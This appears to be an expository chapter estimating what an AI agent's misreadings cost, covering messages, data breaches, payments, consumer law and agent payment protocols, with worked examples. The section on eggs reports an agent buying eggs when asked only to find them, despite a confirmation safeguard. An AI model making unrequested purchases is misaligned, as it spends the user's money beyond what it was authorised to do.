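The $30 covers the reviewer's comment and a second attempt. If the misreading is caught after merging, the team also has to trace the problem and adjust later work. If it is caught after release, the team has to restore data and deal with customers. Misreadings caught late make up one in 20 of the total but account for 81% of the error cost.

Catching one more misreading in every 100 during review, instead of after release, would reduce C by $39.70, while making every correction in review free would reduce it by only $24. The team should therefore focus on catching more misreadings in review, even if each correction takes a little longer.

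The first figure to question is the 80% of misreadings that review is assumed to catch. In the experiment on silent defects, participants fixed only 39%. If review caught 39% of misreadings and the rest split between the two later stages in the same proportion as before, C would be about $690. With no review, C would be about $1,113, which is $866 more than the original estimate. If the agent misreads 5% of requests, review at the 80% rate would therefore save about $43 per change, before counting the other faults that reviewers find. The team should compare that saving with the cost of a review.

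The table also has no row for misreadings that nobody catches. If 2% of misreadings moved from the review row to such a row, and each cost $6,000, C would rise by about $119.

The team could also reduce the cost of catching an error late by releasing each change to a tenth of its customers first. If it caught half of the late errors at that point, for $400 each instead of $4,000, the contribution from releases would fall from $200 to $110. This assumes the cost is proportional to the number of customers affected, which wouldn't be true if the nightly job deleted everyone's orders from a shared database.

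If C is $246.50 and a question costs $5 of the developer's time, the agent should ask whenever it estimates more than a 2% chance that it has misread the request. If C is $690, the threshold is 0.7%. The agent could also show the developer a sketch of the new page with the words "orders older than one year will be permanently deleted" before any orders are at risk. The developer would need only a few seconds to object.

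## Sending messages and making payments

A message or a payment can reach another person within seconds, and repairing a mistake then depends partly on what that person does. A code change, by contrast, usually waits on someone's computer or in review before it affects a customer.

### Wrong recipient, wrong content and unintended commitment

A manager at a letting agency tells an AI agent, "let Priya know March is fine." Priya is a tenant who has asked to move a boiler inspection to some time in March. The agent could misread the request in three ways:

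- Wrong recipient. It writes to a different Priya, who has applied for another flat, and the message includes the tenant's address and the dates she will be away.
- Wrong content. It writes to the right Priya but confirms 3 March, a date she had mentioned as an example.
- Unintended commitment. Priya had also asked to renew her lease from March at the current rent, and the agent accepts.

The first error discloses information, and the harm occurs when the wrong Priya reads the message. A correction can repair the second error if it reaches the tenant before she acts on the wrong date. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she has already taken an unpaid day off, which costs her £120. That adds £36 to the error cost C, even though the agency doesn't pay it.

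The third error costs the agency the lower of two amounts, the cost of keeping the promise and the cost of getting out of it. If the rent was due to rise by £50 a month, keeping the promise for a year costs £600. If the tenant would accept an apology and £100 off, the agency loses £100. But if she has a binding agreement and prefers to keep it, the agency loses the full £600.

### How long a sender can take a message back

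To let users undo a message, some mail and chat services hold it for a few seconds before sending it, and others try to delete it after delivery. The limits below come from Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, Microsoft's support pages, Apple's *How to unsend messages on your iPhone*, Signal's *Delete for everyone* and Morgan's *WhatsApp tips and tricks*.

| Service | Time limit | What can remain |
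|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds | Nothing, because Gmail hasn't sent the message yet |
| Outlook.com (personal accounts) | Up to 30 seconds, if the user has turned the delay on | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Outlook (work and school accounts) | No fixed limit, but only within one organisation | Copies that a recipient forwarded by hand |
| iMessage | 2 minutes | A notice that the sender withdrew a message; the message itself on some older devices |
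| Signal | 24 hours | Replies that quote the message |
| WhatsApp | About two days | A notice that the sender deleted a message |

Gmail gives users only five seconds by default to undo sending an email, according to Levine (2023) in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. On Slack, a workplace chat service, workspace owners can decide who may delete or unsend messages, according to Slack's *Manage permissions for message editing and deletion*. An agent may therefore have permission to post a message but not to remove it.

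Microsoft's pages give conflicting accounts of when work email can be recalled. The support page limits recall to messages that the recipient hasn't opened. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) describes a newer system that can also remove messages people have read, unless an administrator turns that off. The 2023 page gives an average success rate above 90% for the newer system, compared with 40% for the older one. A recall counts as successful if the message is removed from the mailbox, even if the recipient has already read it.

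The same problem affects any deletion after delivery. When WhatsApp's delete feature was new, the company warned that recipients might see a message before the sender deleted it (MacRumors, 2017). The undo window W for a disclosure therefore closes when the recipient reads the message, even if the delete button works for another two days.

A simple race shows how much this matters. Let m be the user's average noticing time, b the average time until the recipient reads the message, and W the time limit for deletion. If both times are independent and follow exponential distributions, the chance that the user deletes the message before anyone reads it is

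**b/(m + b) × (1 − e^(−W(1/m + 1/b))).**

Suppose the user takes 10 minutes on average to notice the error:

| Time limit for deletion | Recipient reads after 30 minutes on average | Recipient reads after 3 minutes on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 17.6% | 13.4% |
| 24 hours | 75.0% | 23.1% |

If the recipient reads messages quickly, making the time limit 720 times as long less than doubles the chance of a timely deletion. In this model, that chance can't exceed b/(m + b), however long the limit is. The experiments on silent defects suggest that real noticing times are less regular than the model's.

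Holding a message before delivery gives the user time to catch an error before the recipient can read it. If the user again takes 10 minutes on average to notice the error, a 10-minute hold would give them a 63% chance of catching it, whatever the recipient's habits. The hold would also delay every correct message by 10 minutes, and the user has to be able to see the message during that time. An agent that sends mail through a programming interface may bypass the delay that the Undo button gives a person, so the agent's developer may have to build a delay.

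### Personal data sent to the wrong person

Many countries require organisations to report serious leaks of personal data, so regulators have counts of messages that reached the wrong person. Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 6,521 valid breach notifications in 2025, and half of the notified cases came from correspondence, including paper letters, sent to the wrong recipient, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In the UK, misdirected email was the most common type of incident reported to the regulator in the last quarter of 2024, making up 21% of the total, according to Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025). The two shares aren't comparable, because they cover different kinds of message and different sets of incidents.

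Most of these errors affect very few people. The *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024* (2025) from the OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, lists 71 breaches in which someone emailed personal information to the wrong recipient. They affected a median of one person and an average of 17. In another 13 breaches, the sender failed to use the BCC field, which hides recipients' addresses from each other. Those breaches affected a median of 47 people and an average of 244.

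Multiplying the averages by the counts gives about 1,200 people affected by the 71 wrong-recipient cases and about 3,200 by the 13 visible mailing lists. So an agent that misreads "send this to the parents" as one message with every address showing can expose more people than an agent that picks the wrong parent. The loss per person may be smaller, since exposing an email address usually does less harm than exposing a medical report.

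These figures can't give an error rate for agents because they omit the number of messages sent correctly and any errors that nobody noticed or reported. They are more useful for estimating severity. The DPC found that 55% of the breaches reported to it posed a low risk or no identifiable risk to the people concerned.

Even a harmless error creates work. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart, an organisation has to record every personal data breach. Guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, sets out what to do after an email reaches the wrong person:

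- Start a log of what happened and who is involved.
- Try to contain the breach, for example by asking the recipient to delete the message.
- Assess the risk to the people whose data it contained.
- Report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours if it meets the threshold.
- Tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high.

The ICO gives the example of a hair appointment reminder that goes to the wrong customer, who deletes it. The salon probably doesn't need to tell the regulator or the customer. A private individual whose agent sends a family photo to the wrong cousin has no such duties, because the GDPR doesn't cover purely personal activities.

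The 72 hours start when the organisation discovers the breach, not when the agent sends the message. A long noticing time T therefore doesn't reduce the time left to report the breach, but it gives the recipient longer to copy or forward the data.

Suppose logging, containing and assessing a misdirected email takes two hours of staff time at £40 an hour, and one in five cases needs a report and letters that take another 10 hours. The average cost is £80 + 0.2 × £400, or £160, excluding any harm to the person whose data leaked. If the staff notice only after the recipient has read the email, this cost belongs in the lasting loss L.

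Reporting a breach doesn't necessarily lead to a penalty. The ICO says its main aim is to give advice that helps organisations avoid similar incidents. Failing to report can make matters worse. Two of the DPC's fines in 2025, €125,000 for the City of Dublin Education and Training Board and €98,000 for the University of Limerick, were for breaking the notification rules as well as for poor security.

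### What Air Canada owed for its chatbot's answer

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for them within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two full-price flights on that basis. Air Canada refused him a refund because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

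British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the answer against another page of the site.

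The chatbot apparently interpreted Moffatt's question correctly but gave a wrong answer. The decision is still relevant to misreadings, because a customer who receives a wrong message usually can't tell whether a misreading caused it. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that harms them when they reasonably rely on it. It didn't find that the chatbot had made a contract.

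Air Canada had to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. Most of that isn't part of C for the airline. If the chatbot had answered correctly, Moffatt might have applied before travelling and paid the reduced fare, and the damages only returned the airline to that position. Relative to a correct answer, its loss was the fees, some interest, months of staff time and a great deal of bad publicity. If a correct answer would have led Moffatt not to fly, the airline kept about C$979 that it would not otherwise have received.

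The decision has limited legal weight because, as Business Law Today notes, it didn't come from a court. But it gives a company a reason to include customers' reliance on a wrong message when estimating the message's cost, and to multiply that cost by the number of customers who could receive the same message.

### How final a payment is

A payment can be easy or almost impossible to recover depending on the method, even when the amount and the mistake are the same.

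| Method | When it becomes final | Right to cancel | Chance of recovery after a mistake | Who bears the loss if recovery fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card purchase | The bank can reverse some payments for months | Depends on the seller's policy and consumer law | High for returnable goods | Usually the buyer, if the seller did nothing wrong |
| Ordinary bank transfer | From the same day to a few working days | Sometimes, before the bank processes it | Depends mainly on the recipient | Usually the payer |
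| Instant transfer | Within seconds | None once sent | Depends almost entirely on the recipient | Usually the payer |
| International remittance from the US | When the recipient collects or receives the money | Generally 30 minutes | Full within the 30 minutes, if nobody has collected the money | Usually the payer, unless the provider made the error |
| Cryptocurrency | Once the network confirms it, often within minutes or an hour | None | Low unless the recipient cooperates | The payer |

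Card payments are known for being reversible because banks can take money back from a seller through a chargeback. This helps when goods don't arrive or don't match the seller's description. It is little help when the agent buys the wrong thing, such as a white kettle for a user who wanted a black one, because the seller delivered what the agent ordered and the kettle matched the listing.

The right to return goods matters more. In the UK, the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 let consumers cancel most online purchases for any reason within 14 days after delivery, though they may have to pay the return postage. EU consumers have a similar right, and since June 2026 online sellers there have had to provide a clearly labelled way to withdraw on their websites. Exceptions include custom-made goods, perishable food and hotel bookings for particular dates. The US has no general federal right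 to return an online purchase, so buyers there usually depend on the shop's policy.

Ordinary transfers are less distinct from instant ones than the table suggests. Most one-off transfers between UK bank accounts go through Faster Payments and arrive almost at once. In the US, many transfers still use the Automated Clearing House (ACH), which handles payments in batches. ACH rules allow a reversal within five banking days if the payment went to the wrong person or was for the wrong amount, but the money may no longer be in the recipient's account.

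The 30-minute right to cancel a remittance comes from Regulation E, the US rules on electronic transfers. Users would notice about 95% of mistakes within that time, assuming the same noticing times as for the email to the wrong Sam. But the right ends once the recipient collects the cash, even if that happens after only five minutes.

### Rules for money sent to the wrong account

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank that pays the account number the customer supplied has carried out the payment correctly, even if the number was wrong. The bank doesn't have to refund the customer, but it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money and, if those fail, give the customer the information they need to make a legal claim. EU law has an equivalent rule. The customer can usually demand the money back from the person who received it by mistake, but a court claim over a few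 hundred pounds may take more effort than it is worth.

UK banks also have a voluntary procedure for mistaken payments. The payer's bank contacts the recipient's bank within two working days, and if the recipient doesn't dispute the claim, the money normally comes back within 20 working days. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse many victims of payment fraud up to £85,000. This requirement doesn't cover a payment that an agent sent to the wrong person by mistake, because nobody deceived the payer.

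Banks in the UK and the euro area check whether the name on a transfer matches the account before they send the money. The Instant Payments Regulation has required this in the euro area since October 2025. These checks catch mistyped numbers, but they don't catch an agent that misreads a request and chooses the wrong Sam from the address book, because that Sam's name and account number match.

### Whether an agent's mistake counts as unauthorised

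Consumers get much stronger protection when a payment is unauthorised, for example when a thief uses their card. In the US, a consumer who reports a lost or stolen bank card within two business days generally loses no more than $50. Whether the same protection covers a payment by the consumer's own agent depends on whether the law counts that payment as authorised.

Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one made by another person without actual authority and without benefit to the consumer. It excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave them. A software agent isn't a person in this sense, but the comparison suggests that a user who connects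 an agent to a bank account will usually bear the cost when it misreads a request.

US credit-card rules lead to a similar result for a different reason. A use of the card is unauthorised only if whoever used it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Someone who lets an agent shop with a stored card has probably given it at least apparent authority, so a seller can reasonably treat the agent's orders as the cardholder's.

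In the UK and EU, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form they had agreed with the bank. A user who approves "£400 to Sam Reed" in a banking app has authorised the payment, even if they were thinking of Sam Reid. The law is less clear if the agent logs in with the user's password and nobody approves that payment. The bank may then argue that the user consented through the agent or was grossly negligent in sharing the password. Lawmakers wrote these rules before agents could make payments, so a refund is too uncertain to count on when estimating C.

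US contract law has a rule about mistakes involving software that sounds more helpful than it is. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. An automated online shop is one. Section 10 lets an individual cancel the effect of an error they made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, provided that:

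- the electronic agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error;
- they promptly tell the other party about the error;
- they take reasonable steps to return what they received;
- they haven't used it or benefited from it.

If a shopper types 11 instead of 1 and the shop takes the order without a confirmation page, the shopper can cancel the order. If the shopper's agent orders 11 because it misread the request, this right might not apply, since it covers an error by "the individual" and a court might not count the agent's error as the shopper's. Most shops also show a confirmation page, which probably counts as a chance to correct the error even if only the agent saw it.

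UETA also recognises contracts between two electronic agents even when no person has looked at the terms. Errors outside the special rule fall under the ordinary law of mistake, which usually lets a buyer cancel over a one-sided error only if the seller had reason to know about it or if enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. An order for 1,000 kettles from a one-bedroom flat might qualify, but an order for a single kettle of the wrong model wouldn't.

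### Eggs bought without asking

In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator instead bought a dozen through the grocery service Instacart, for $31.43 including fees and a tip. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before completing a purchase, but that safeguard failed.

The agent treated a request to find something as a request to buy it. Fowler did receive the eggs, so C is at most the price, not counting the time he spent on it. If the eggs were worth $8 to him, he lost about $23. A single case can't show how often agents make such purchases, and small ones may go unreported because complaining isn't worth the time.

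### What payment protocols record

Since 2025, technology and payment companies have published protocols that let agents make payments that sellers and banks can recognise. Some protocols also keep evidence of what the user approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses signed digital records called mandates. The signature lets others check who approved a record and whether anyone has changed it since.

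When the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the user signs a cart mandate listing the items, the seller and the price. When the user wants the agent to buy something later, they sign an intent mandate. In the original version, this contained a plain-language description of the purchase, an expiry time and optional limits, such as approved sellers or a requirement that the goods be refundable. A separate payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part.

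The narrower Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe also released in September 2025, gives the agent a payment token that works only for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. In March 2026 Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a format for linking a user's instructions to the resulting transaction in a record that is hard to alter.

Records like these can settle whether an agent exceeded its instructions. If a user signed a mandate with a £60 limit and the agent spent £90, the record supports a claim that the agent overspent. The records are less useful when the agent misread the request before the user signed. Suppose a user asks for "size 8 running shoes", meaning UK size 8, and the agent prepares a mandate for US size 8. If the user signs without noticing, the record is evidence that they approved the US size.

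In AP2's intent mandate, the agent writes a description of the user's request and the user confirms it. The user can catch a misreading at that point, but if they miss it, a dispute will be judged by the agent's words instead of the user's. Keeping the original request beside the description would at least show where the meaning changed, though it wouldn't oblige an innocent seller to accept a return.

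The limits may reduce C more than the evidence does. Even without proof of what the user meant, a spending cap reduces the largest possible loss, and requiring refundable goods replaces much of L with the smaller repair cost K.

### A wrong item that the buyer can return

Suppose a UK user asks an agent to order "another filter" and the agent buys one for the wrong machine. The filter costs £60, and returning it costs £15 in postage and time. There is a 10% chance that the user misses the return deadline. In that case they keep a filter worth £10 to them, for a loss of £50. The delay does no harm, and the right filter costs the same as it would have before. The error cost is

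C = 0.90 × £15 + 0.10 × £50 = £18.50.

The price of the filter has little effect on C because the user usually gets the money back. The return cost matters most, and doubling it to £30 raises C to £32. An agent can often look up the return cost before buying. If two shops sell the filter for £60 and one offers free returns at a nearby store, buying there reduces C more than any improvement in the user's attention would. For very cheap items, the return cost stops mattering because nobody would spend £15 to return a £6 filter.

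### £400 to the wrong payee

Now suppose the user asks an agent to pay a builder called Sam £400, and the agent sends an instant transfer to a former flatmate called Sam. The user gets the money back half the time. Trying to recover it takes £20 worth of the user's time whether or not it works. The real builder is happy to wait a few days. The error cost is

C = £20 + 0.50 × £400 = £220.

The second £400, which goes to the builder, isn't a loss because the user owed it anyway. Halving and doubling the inputs shows which of them matter in each estimate:

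| Estimate | Input | Starting value | C if halved | C if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong filter | Return cost | £15 | £11.75 | £32.00 |
| Wrong filter | Loss if not returned | £50 | £16.00 | £23.50 |
| Wrong filter | Chance of missing the deadline | 10% | £16.75 | £22.00 |
| Wrong payee | Chance of losing the money | 50% | £120 | £420 |
| Wrong payee | Effort of trying to recover it | £20 | £210 | £240 |

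For the transfer, the chance of losing the money affects the expected cost far more than the effort does. Halving or doubling the amount would change the cost as much as halving or doubling that chance, but the agent knows the amount before it pays, while it has to estimate whether the recipient will cooperate.

The 50% recovery rate is an assumption, and it could easily be wrong for a misreading. An agent that misreads a name tends to choose someone the user already knows. A former flatmate is easier to contact than a stranger who was paid because of a mistyped account number, and perhaps more willing to return the money. If recovery succeeded 90% of the time, C would fall to £60.

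How quickly the user reports the mistake could matter as much as the recipient's honesty. Suppose recovery works 80% of the time when the user reports the mistake the same day, but only 20% of the time a month later, after the recipient has spent the money. If half of users notice the same day and the rest after a month, the overall rate is still 50%, but C is £100 for the first group and £340 for the second. An immediate notification with the payee's full name and the amount would therefore be worth sending, even though the transfer is final.

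If a question costs £1 of the user's time, the agent should ask about the filter when the chance of a misreading is above 5.4%, and about the transfer when it is above 0.45%. The question should make clear who the recipient is, because a user thinking of the builder would say yes to "Pay Sam £400?" but probably no to "Pay Sam Reed, your former flatmate, £400?"
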